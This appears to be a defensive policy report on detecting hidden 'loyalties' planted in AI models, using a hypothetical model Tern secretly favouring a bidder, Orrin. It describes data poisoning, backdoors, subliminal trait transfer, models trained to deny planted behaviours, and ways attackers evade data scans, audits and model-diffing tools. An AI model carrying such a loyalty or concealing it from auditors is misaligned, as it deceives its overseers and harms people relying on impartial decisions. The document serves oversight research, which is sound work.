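The proof shows that Corvane ran the scan, F, correctly, even if F fails to detect a hidden loyalty. For example, a search for "Orrin" would miss examples that teach Tern to prefer bidders with Orrin's typical contract terms. An insider who knows the scan in advance can also rewrite examples until they pass, so the regulator should reveal the scan only after Corvane has committed to the data.

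Some judgements are hard to turn into a program, so a computation may have to consult an outside source, such as a human reviewer, a laboratory experiment or the web. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that, in a standard theoretical model, no zero-knowledge method can cover all such computations, even if both sides may spend much longer on the proof than the computation took. A method can cover them if the source signs each answer. Reviewers could read suspicious examples at Corvane's offices and sign their verdicts, and Corvane could then prove that the published total matches those verdicts. But the reviewers would see the examples, and their verdicts could still be wrong.

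Scher and Thiergart suggest having a trusted AI system examine sensitive data and release only a harmless result. The system could scan the data more subtly than any fixed rule could. They warn that a model capable enough to do this may not be trustworthy, and that it would have to resist text designed to manipulate it. Poisoned training data is an obvious place to hide such text.

### Where proofs could be used first

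Small adapters look like the best place to start. Suppose Corvane builds Tern by training an adapter on a public 7-billion-parameter model, using 10,000 private examples of up to 2,048 tokens. At the 253 seconds per update that Xia and colleagues measured, proving one update for each example would take about 700 processor-hours, or $1,400 at $2 an hour. Corvane could run the proofs on many processors at once after training. Proving every update would expose even one undeclared step, which random checks would probably miss.

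The public body could compare the hash of the main model with the publisher's, so only the adapter's training would be secret. Checking each proof separately would take the regulator another 110 hours, but Akgül and colleagues combine the proofs into a single certificate that takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. Corvane would also have to serve the adapter produced by the proof's whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary training would give slightly different weights. Akgül and colleagues report only a small loss of quality from such approximations.

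The last stage of post-training might come next, if it is short and uses a fixed set of examples. For reinforcement learning, Peigné and colleagues recommend starting with tasks that a simple program can score, such as mathematics and coding. If another model does the scoring, the developer must also prove how it trained that model, because a scorer loyal to Orrin could pass its preference on to Tern.

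For pretraining, a developer could record commitments now and produce proofs later, when a regulator asks or the methods improve. Xia and colleagues call this "commit first, prove later". It works only if the developer keeps the data and enough checkpoints to reconstruct the chosen steps. For a 405-billion-parameter model, each saved copy of the weights takes up about 810 gigabytes.

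## Searching the declared training data for a loyalty

In Case D, the examples that teach Tern to favour Orrin are part of the data Corvane declares, so checks based on attestation, reruns, training records and proofs of training all pass. To find the source of the loyalty, someone has to search the data, and their chance of success depends first on how much of it Corvane lets them see.

### Four levels of disclosure

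| What the developer discloses | What a reader can do with it | What it could reveal in Case D |
|---|---|---|
| **A public summary** | Learn the kinds of data, their rough size and their dates | Almost nothing |
| **A list of sources** | Ask who wrote, owned or sold each dataset | That a supplier has ties to Orrin |
| **Searchable access** | Look up a name or phrase and count the matches | An unusual number of examples about Orrin, if they name it |
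| **The full data, in training order** | Scan every document and match it to a training step | Any example that a scanner or reader can recognise |

A list of data sources helps if whoever planted the loyalty was careless. If the list named a consultancy owned by one of Orrin's directors as the supplier of 2,000 sample bid comparisons, a regulator would know to inspect those first. With searchable access to the data, the regulator could count how often Orrin appears and compare that with the counts for rivals of a similar size. Anyone can already search the training data of fully open models such as Olmo 3, but not that of the leading commercial models.

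### What the law requires

In July 2025 the European Commission issued a template for the public summary of training content that the European Union's AI Act requires. Providers give the size of the data in broad ranges, describe its origins, such as public datasets, licensed material, web pages, users and other AI models, and name the largest public datasets. For web pages, they list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content collected from them, with a shorter list for small companies. If the data included a poisoned page from a large code-sharing site, the summary would therefore show only the site's domain name.

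The Commission can now fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they fail to publish a proper summary. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, covering 12 topics, before they offer a system or a substantial update to one to Californians (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The summary must give the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points and the dates of collection. It must also state whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material and whether the developer used synthetic data (data generated by AI models). The law applies to companies of any size. Its text, in ETO AGORA's *California AB 2013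 (AI Training Data)*, counts fine-tuning as training, so Corvane would have to include its post-training data.

An earlier draft of the law asked for a "description of each dataset". The law firm ECJ explains that lawmakers replaced this with a "high-level summary" because a developer's choice of datasets might itself be proprietary. ECJ doubts that one summary of all the datasets would serve the law's purpose, since a list of sources need not show who supplied which dataset. The research group LawAI says the statute covers the sources and technical characteristics of data but does not require developers to report on bias. Another law firm, Goodwin (2026), found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries describe only general categories of data and identify no specific dataset.

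AB 2013 sets no penalties, so the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that training datasets are trade secrets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge faulted the company for relying on generalisations and hypotheticals.

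The company, now called SpaceXAI, argued its appeal on 18 November. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the duty to publish remains in force. The appeal could affect much more than training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling that would undermine disclosure laws nationwide. LawAI thinks a ruling that accepted the company's arguments would also call California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act into question.

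### Why a summary cannot expose a few hundred documents

Banerjee and Aarne's figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from a 2025 paper by Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models of up to 13 billion parameters from scratch, including 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a particular phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

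The researchers counted about 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents, more than the 287,500 that Banerjee and Aarne's average implies but still only 0.00016% of the text the largest models trained on. If Corvane reported the size of a dataset that size to the nearest billion tokens, adding the poisoned documents would not change the figure. Adding them also would not change a truthful account of when Corvane collected the data or how it removed duplicates.

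Producing gibberish is much simpler than favouring a bidder. Souly and colleagues did not test more complex behaviours, or whether the effect would survive the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a different planted behaviour. The figure of 250 therefore shows that a harmful addition can be very small, but not how many examples a loyalty like Tern's would take.

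Banerjee and Aarne describe a real case of the outside route. In 2025, a security researcher placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from it, and users could then get around the model's safety training.

### A million false alarms

Suppose a regulator gets Corvane's full pretraining data, which consists of a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned. Its scanner has 99% recall, meaning that it flags 99% of the poisoned documents, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, meaning that it also flags one clean document in every thousand. Few real scanners would do so well. The scanner flags

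250 × 0.99 ≈ 248 poisoned documents

999,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000 clean documents

Only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. If a person needs a minute to judge each flagged document, reviewing them all will take about 16,700 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work. False alarms would outnumber real finds unless the scanner wrongly flagged at most one clean document in four million.

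The regulator may not have to read all the flagged documents, because finding one poisoned document would be enough to show that someone had tampered with the data. It would have to find every one only if it wanted to clean the dataset. If staff read 12,000 of the flagged documents, chosen at random, they would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 248 that are poisoned. That would take 200 hours, which is feasible for a regulator. Recognising a poisoned document would be harder, because a bid comparison in which Orrin narrowly beats a rival looks like ordinary business writing. It may seem suspicious only beside dozens of others with the same result.

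A developer that filters its data before training faces a similar problem, because even a filter that catches nearly all poisoned text does not make the dataset safe. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a filter that catches 99.9% of it. An attacker could compensate by planting a thousand times as much, about 287 million tokens, which would still be only 0.00029% of a 100-trillion-token dataset. This calculation assumes that 250 surviving documents would be enough to poison a model with 5 trillion parameters, hundreds of times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested, and it ignores the chance that someone would notice 250,000 similar documents.

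Banerjee and Aarne think the examples behind a known behaviour should be easier to find than poison in general. If 100,000 of the billion documents concern public contracts, and the poisoned ones are among them, running the same scanner on only those 100,000 raises about 100 false alarms. The ownership statements that developers must file in New York from 2027 could suggest names to search for. A targeted search fails if the poisoned examples are about another subject, or if the loyalty is to someone the regulator has not thought of.

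### Why to start with post-training data

The results are much better for post-training data because there is less of it to scan. The figures in the table are based on the same scanner, 250 poisoned examples and one minute to check each flagged item.

| Size of the dataset | Poisoned items flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged items that are poisoned | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
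| **1 billion documents** (pretraining) | 248 | 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 16,700 hours |
| **1 million examples** (large post-training set) | 248 | 1,000 | 20% | 21 hours |
| **50,000 examples** (small post-training set) | 248 | 50 | 83% | 5 hours |

A small post-training set is also cheap to scan. If its 50,000 conversations average 500 tokens each, scanning them all with a language model priced at $1 per million tokens would cost $25. At the same price, scanning 400 billion tokens of pretraining text would cost $400,000. That is a lot for a regulator's ordinary inspection, but far less than the estimated $140 million cost of repeating a large training run.

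Post-training data also deserves attention because it is the most likely route for an insider. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check it less rigorously than public web text, because they expect attacks from outside and may underestimate the risk from their own staff. It also comes late in training, so less clean text follows that might weaken the effect of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning as well. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to whether the attack worked. A company therefore can't count on diluting a small batch of bad examples with many good ones.

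An investigator can also check where each file came from and who handled it, instead of reading individual examples. Companies often buy or commission post-training data in batches, so 50,000 conversations might come from only 40 files. For each file, Corvane could record who supplied it, who approved it and every change since. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite undetected and approval by more than one person for each change. If one file came from a contractor nobody at Corvane can identify, the regulator can start with that file, even if the scanner found nothing in it.

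### What happened when researchers scanned for a loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested scanning training data for a loyalty they had planted. They trained versions of the open model Qwen-2.5 to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. They then drew 100 random conversations from each training mixture, in which 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data was poisoned, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5.

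| Share of the mixture that was poisoned | Conversations with the top rating | Poisoned ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| **12.5%** | 7 | 5 |
| **6.25%** | 5 | 3 |
| **3.125%** | 3 | 1 |

These results are encouraging, because a single correct alarm is enough to start an investigation. But the samples are so small that five out of seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36% to 92%, and one out of three with a rate anywhere from 6% to 79%.

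The scanner was also much less accurate than the one in the example above. The 300 conversations should have included about 22 poisoned ones, and nine of those got the top rating, so it caught roughly 40%. Six clean conversations also got the top rating, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. At those rates, a scan of 50,000 conversations with 250 poisoned ones would find about 100 of them and raise about 1,100 false alarms. Someone could check all the flagged conversations in 20 hours, so the scan would probably expose the tampering, though it would miss more than half of the poisoned conversations.

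Sampling only 100 conversations would not work for Tern. If 250 of the 50,000 are poisoned, a random sample of that size has a 39% chance of containing any. Tern's examples would also be harder to recognise, because recommending Orrin can look ordinary, while encouraging political violence is alarming in any conversation.

In the paper, a simple planted response to a fixed phrase took fewer than 1,000 training examples, but the loyalty took a training file of about 60,000 conversations. If flexible loyalties generally need that much data, they will be easier to find than the figure of 250 suggests. The researchers attribute the difference to the complexity of the behaviour, but a more skilful attacker might need less data.

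Lamerton and Roger also found that questioning the trained models from outside rarely revealed the loyalty. They consider scanning the data a primary defence, but warn that it might miss subtler training data entirely.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A scanner that looks for suspicious content can miss traits that models acquire from text unrelated to those traits, an effect that Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments. A "teacher" model told to love cats wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers discarded every reply that contained anything else. A "student" model trained on the remaining replies sometimes began to name the cat as its favourite animal.

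According to Banerjee and Aarne, this works only if teacher and student come from the same base model. This may be because two such models encode behaviour in similar ways, so a student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves towards the teacher's other preferences. A person reading the numbers would see no sign of those preferences.

Researchers disagree about how serious a threat this poses. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small adapter. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student named the wolf in 50% of its answers under the prompt it had seen in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unstable way to pass on a trait. But their experiments used open models. The original researchers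 found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning service.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution besides subliminal learning. It found that poisoned data can defeat defences that examine only the data, even when the defender knows about the attack and the models involved are unrelated. So a clean scan is useful evidence against crude tampering but can't rule out Case D.

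### Tracing the models that wrote and graded the data

The content of an example can look harmless, so an investigator also needs to know where the example came from. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which model generated each synthetic example, and to take special care with data written by the model they are training, because the teacher and student models then share a base model. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) suggests that companies add data generated partway through training only if they have tracked and vetted its origin.

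The record should also include the models that grade answers. Suppose an older version of Tern writes 20,000 practice comparisons, and a model from another company scores them. If the older Tern is loyal to Orrin, it could pass that loyalty to the new version through the comparisons. If the grader is disloyal instead, an honest model may have written every answer, and someone who read only the comparisons would miss the bias because it lies in which answers scored higher.

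For each synthetic example, Corvane should therefore be able to produce the hash of the weights that generated it, along with the system prompt and any adapter in use. For each score, it needs the same details about the grader, plus the criteria the grader applied. California requires developers to state only whether they used synthetic data. The European template also calls for the names of any models on the market that providers used to generate it. But a product name does not identify a particular set of weights, and a model that only scored answers may not count as having generated any data.

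The record then has to go back further, because each generator and grader had its own training data. Even the small project in *It's Just a Small Weapon* used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to write and grade its training material, so a full investigation would need both companies' training records. If every model relied on three others, going back four generations could involve up to 120 models, although many would probably be the same.

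An investigator could stop tracing the chain at a model whose own data someone has already searched, or at one too old to matter. For example, if a public log recorded a model's hash before Orrin was founded, nobody can have trained that model to favour Orrin by name, though it might still be loyal to Orrin's eventual owner. Some branches will end because records are missing. For pretraining, the chain will always be incomplete, because web pages contain a lot of AI-written text whose origin nobody recorded. The investigator could sensibly begin with the models that wrote or graded the data for the last stages of post-training.

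### Who should see the data

Publishing all the training data would make it easiest to search, but would expose people who never agreed to it. Post-training data, the most useful part to search, can also be the most personal. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's California summary lists information from users among its sources. Even a search tool that showed only short extracts would let someone look up a former partner's name. But secrecy can also harm privacy. In a brief supporting California in the xAI case, two organisations and a group of AI researchers argued that undisclosed training data can conceal personal information, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

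Copyright is another obstacle, because a developer usually has no right to republish the books and articles it trained on. It may also keep its list of sources short for fear that a detailed one would invite lawsuits. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a copyright case in which Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material. The judge told Meta's lawyers that this seemed "rather fanciful". Since a list can be incomplete even in court, a regulator should check Corvane's list against the hashes in its training record.

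California is also considering AB 412, a bill that would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that nobody could realistically comply, because the necessary information often does not exist. This objection is much weaker against a search for loyalties, because Corvane can keep a file, hash it and record where it came from even if it does not know who owns the rights.

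These problems are smaller if only a regulator sees the full data. Its staff could search the files at Corvane's offices, under a duty of secrecy, and take away only their findings. The public would still get a summary and a list of sources. Corvane could also prove simple facts about the hidden data, but only those covered by a search that someone has thought to specify.

Restricting access also makes it harder for attackers to learn which sources a developer collects and what its filters let through. Banerjee and Aarne would keep filters confidential and divide the work among teams so that few employees understand the whole system. They admit that this slows the work and concentrates power in those few, any of whom could be the insider. To check the filter without learning how it works, the regulator could take a copy of the data, add harmless examples praising an invented company, and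 count how many the filter catches.

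## Testing the weights directly

An auditor can examine the finished model when training records are unavailable, or when they are complete and truthful but nobody has managed to search all the data they list. Corvane, for example, may have lost Tern's records, or may have built Tern on a model whose developer won't share its records. The method applies however a loyalty got into the weights, including through undeclared training (Case C) and poisoned examples (Case D).

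It makes sense to begin with cheap tests that need only questions and answers:

1. List the people, companies and states that might plausibly be Tern's principal.
2. Give Tern matched cases that differ only in whether a listed principal or a comparable outsider stands to gain.
3. Run automated audits to look for behaviour that nobody thought to list.
4. Use access to the weights to look for signs that one name has special influence on what Tern does.

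### Listing principals and swapping names

Loyalties are easier for an auditor to look for than strange behaviour in general, because each has a particular beneficiary and the auditor can list the likely ones. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls this a "tractable defensive foothold". For Tern, the list would include Corvane's founders, executives and large investors, the companies they own, the suppliers of its training data, governments with influence over Corvane, and firms that often bid for its customers' contracts.

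For each name, the auditor takes a real past tender and writes two bids of equal merit, one from Orrin and one from a rival of similar size and reputation. Tern compares them, then compares them again with the names swapped. The auditor also varies which bid comes first, in case Tern favours the first one it reads. If Tern is impartial, it should choose Orrin about half the time.

If a loyal Tern chose Orrin 60% of the time, 200 comparisons would have about an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result. With 100 names on the list, the auditor needs a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, which raises the number to about 460 per name, or 46,000 in all. A program can generate that many, but they have to include close bids, because a Tern that helps Orrin only when Orrin's bid is within 2% of the cheapest would pass any test where the bids are far apart.

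The choice of control matters as much as the number of comparisons. Tern might prefer Orrin because newspapers have praised Orrin, so the rival used for comparison needs similarly good press. It also helps to give the same cases to a model without loyalty training, since Lamerton and Roger found that one such model gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts 70% of the time.

*A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI* describes a trial of name-swapping at a weekend hackathon, on a 7-billion-parameter model with a planted loyalty. When the auditor asked directly about hidden loyalties, the model denied having any. But in business and legal scenarios that were identical except for the company's name, it recommended strict regulatory scrutiny for the control company, while for the company it was loyal to, it excused market dominance and suggested public relations strategies. This was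 one person's test of one model, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how often it succeeds.

### Automated audits

Name-swapping can only find principals that are on the list. To find others, an auditor can have an AI agent question the model at length and report anything odd. Earlier research had tested such agents on only a handful of models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 test models from the open model Llama 3.3 70B.

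The researchers chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained each one into four models. Two of the four learned it from 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other two learned it from 40,000 documents describing the behaviour. Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They instructed one Claude model to act out each behaviour and a second to press it for admissions. They then rewrote the replies that revealed the behaviour and trained the test models on the rewritten versions. For half of the models, they used a tougher method that also penalised the original admissions.

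The investigator, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 35.5% |
| **Raw text for the model to continue**, with many automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
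| **Messages the model writes as if it were the user**, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| **Control over the first words of the model's reply**, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| **The same three tools without generated prompts** | 34.5–35.0% |
| **Summaries from Petri**, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| **Steering the model's internal calculations towards honesty** | 22.3% |

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned from documents and had the milder training against admissions, but in only 22.2% on models that learned from conversations and had the tougher training. For the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Unfortunately, that group is more like Case D, where the insider adds examples of Tern favouring Orrin and has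 good reason to train Tern not to admit it.

One of the behaviours resembles a loyalty with a trigger. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed this, and none of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped. But when the investigator agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, both with the milder training. An auditor could similarly ask Tern to write the tenders and bids, and check whether Orrin appears more often than it should.

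Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams of human auditors discovered a model's hidden objective in a smaller, blind game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The objective was to exploit flaws in how the model's training scored answers. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a game in which the models' answers alone were not enough to identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

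### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that Tern is loyal to someone, and an audit finds nothing. Let π be that initial chance and s the audit's success rate on loyal models. If the audit never accuses an honest model, the remaining chance is

π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + 1 − π)

If an audit with the best tool, which has a 58% success rate, finds no loyalty, the chance that the model has one falls from 10% to about 4.5%. At the 22% average for the hardest models, it falls only to 8%. Repeating the audit would help less than the formula suggests, because if one run misses a loyalty, the next will probably miss it too.

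Nobody knows the right value of s for a model like Tern. AuditBench planted every behaviour it tested, using a model much smaller than today's frontier models and narrow training that may have left unusually clear traces. Someone who wanted a loyalty to last could work on it for longer and test it against the same audit tools. But a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might find more.

The assumption about honest models is also untested here. The investigator was told that each model had a planted behaviour and had to make ten guesses, so it would have made ten wrong guesses about an honest model. An auditor should therefore treat the investigator's guesses as leads and check each one against matched controls before accusing anyone.

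### Comparing checkpoints

Because Tern learned about thousands of companies in pretraining, much of what an auditor finds inside it will have nothing to do with loyalty. The auditor can filter out most of this unrelated material by comparing a checkpoint from before a suspect stage of training with one from after, a method researchers call model diffing.

One approach starts with the weights. Let W be one of the matrices of weights inside the model. The change can be written as

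W(after) − W(before) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each term, v is a pattern in the model's internal calculations, u is what the matrix now adds when that pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the effect. The auditor takes the few terms with the largest σ and works out which words each u makes more likely.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model with five planted behaviours, such as mentioning whales whenever a user asked about classical music and taking a negative view of Elon Musk. Their best version ranked a word related to the behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. They knew which words to look for, but an auditor would have to notice "Orrin" in a list of unfamiliar terms.

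Another method, *Diff Mining* (2026), compares the probabilities that the two checkpoints give to possible next words in unrelated text. When Petrowitsch and colleagues tried it on a model that mentioned whales only after a code phrase, it ranked "whale" first. However, an attacker who expects one kind of comparison can train the model to evade it, and no method they tested resisted every evasion, so an auditor should use several methods.

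In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) found a way to exaggerate a hidden preference until it shows up in conversation. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model a preference for the soft drink Fanta that appeared only when drinks came up. They then attached a very small adapter to the original model and trained it to imitate the altered model's probabilities on 5,000 ordinary requests. The adapter was too small to copy every difference, so it mainly picked up the most consistent one, the preference for Fanta. The auditing tool Petri identified the preference in 33% of sessions with the altered model and 100% of sessions with the adapter-equipped model. For a planted preference for owls, the rate rose from 37% to 70%.

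This result is encouraging because a covert preference for a brand is close to what Tern's auditor is looking for. But larger adapters worked much less well, and Talaei and colleagues attribute part of the success to their adapter being similar to the method they used to plant the preference. A loyalty planted another way might be harder to amplify.

Comparing a model's answers with those of the original model can also miss a trained behavior. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports a test of two such methods on a model trained to assume that its users were women. Both detected that the answers had become shorter and less detailed, but neither found the assumption, which had rarely affected the answers to the 1,000 test prompts. The same methods did find undocumented differences between two releases of Google's Gemini, so a customer who has kept a supplier's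 old answers could compare them with new ones to look for changes in the model.

Comparing models can also produce false alarms. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) passed a basic test by reporting no meaningful difference between two identical copies of a model, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that some apparent differences come partly from the comparison tool. Real differences can mislead too. When Petrowitsch and colleagues examined a model with a planted behaviour that switched off refusals, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked high on the list, but they ranked just as high for a control model with the same training prompts and no planted behaviour.

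### How a verified training record helps

All these comparisons need an earlier checkpoint that the auditor can trust. If Corvane's insider can choose the checkpoint, they can supply one that is already loyal to Orrin, and the comparison will show only innocent changes. With a verified record, the auditor can check the checkpoint's hash against it and make the same comparison between the start and end of every training stage.

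The auditor can also use the record to build a control. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists attributing a feature to fine-tuning as a challenge in model diffing. If Corvane's training is repeatable, the auditor can rerun the last stage without a suspect file and give both versions of the model the same matched bids. If Tern's preference for Orrin disappears in the retrained version, the file probably caused it.

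Suppose the post-training data came in 40 files and one of them caused the preference. The auditor could train the model without half of the files, see whether the preference remains, and keep halving the group that contains the file that caused it. Six short training runs would be enough to find it. This would be much quicker than reading 50,000 conversations, and it would work even if each conversation looked harmless, provided that the preference is strong enough to measure and doesn't depend on several files together.

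### Looking for the principal inside the model

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a model loyal to a principal must represent that principal differently from other actors and give their interests special status, so an auditor could look for this status directly. The argument is more convincing for broad loyalties than for narrow ones, since a model that answers a code phrase with a fixed recommendation may not represent anybody's interests. A model also represents every well-known company distinctly in order to answer questions about it, so a distinct representation alone is not evidence of loyalty.

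What the auditor needs to establish is whether Orrin's interests affect Tern's decisions. 2vane, in *LoyalLens*, a hackathon project, fits a line to a model's choices:

y = α + β · m + other terms

Here y is how strongly the model favours the principal's option and m is how much the principal has at stake. A high α means that the model favours the principal in general, while a high β means that it favours the principal more when the principal has more to gain. If Tern favoured Orrin more as contracts got larger, β would be high. In the two models that 2vane tested, the planted loyalty was the general kind, measured by α.

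2vane also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal calculations. It separated a loyal model from its control perfectly, even on prompts that didn't mention the principal. But the two models' training data differed only in about 120 tokens of answers, and the classifier did not work for other principals. Both models had under 2 billion parameters. An auditor of Tern would have no such control unless a training record made it possible to build one.

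If a classifier of this kind finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the property is absent. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), it shows only that a simple linear test could not detect the property at the chosen place in the network.

### The theoretical limit

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviours can evade every efficient test, even one that uses the weights and training data. Whether this limits an audit of Tern depends on how closely the paper's methods of planting them resemble ordinary training.

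The resemblance is loose. The proof for an auditor with full access covers two simple kinds of classifier that rely on randomly chosen features, and the attacker has to tamper with the random numbers. A language model, by contrast, learns nearly all its weights from data. The researchers left open whether the result extends to other popular training methods.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that if poisoned examples can teach a model to recognise a trigger, the same number of labelled examples can teach it to a defender's model, because the defender can run the same training. In tests on four models with 7–9 billion parameters, the attacker's models recognised a learnable secret rule with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's with 85–93%. When Kaneko made the rule too hard to learn, both did no better than chance. This result does not apply to the known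 undetectable backdoors, which use tampered random numbers or direct changes to the weights instead of poisoned data.

This is good news for Case D, but Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a trigger that the defender already knows exists. The defender needs examples of the trigger at work, and an auditor who had hundreds of those for Tern would already know about the loyalty.

A replay can expose direct changes to the weights because they are undeclared steps. To prevent tampering with the random numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply them, or that several servers generate them together. Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the training data, which partly prevents tampering, but the developer still chooses one of the seed's inputs. A regulator should therefore add its own random number after Corvane has committed to the data.

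### Removing a loyalty without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares treating a model that might contain a backdoor to washing your hands without first looking for germs. The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. That answer is very unlikely to be wrong, because whoever planted the errors could not predict which sums the user would request.

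The researchers proved that similar methods work when the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns, and they call this preliminary evidence that the methods could work for real models. Nobody knows how to break a comparison of two bids into random questions whose answers add up to the right decision.

More training does not reliably remove backdoors either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that some survive it. The method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender already knows the trigger. For unknown triggers, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) uses models with eight planted backdoors to test whether removing one weakens others.

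More simply, a public body can replace the suppliers' names with "Bidder A" and "Bidder B" before giving Tern the documents. A loyalty that depends on Orrin's name then can't affect the decision, even if no one has detected it. Tern might still recognise Orrin from its usual contract terms or past projects, so staff would have to remove any of those details that aren't needed for the decision.
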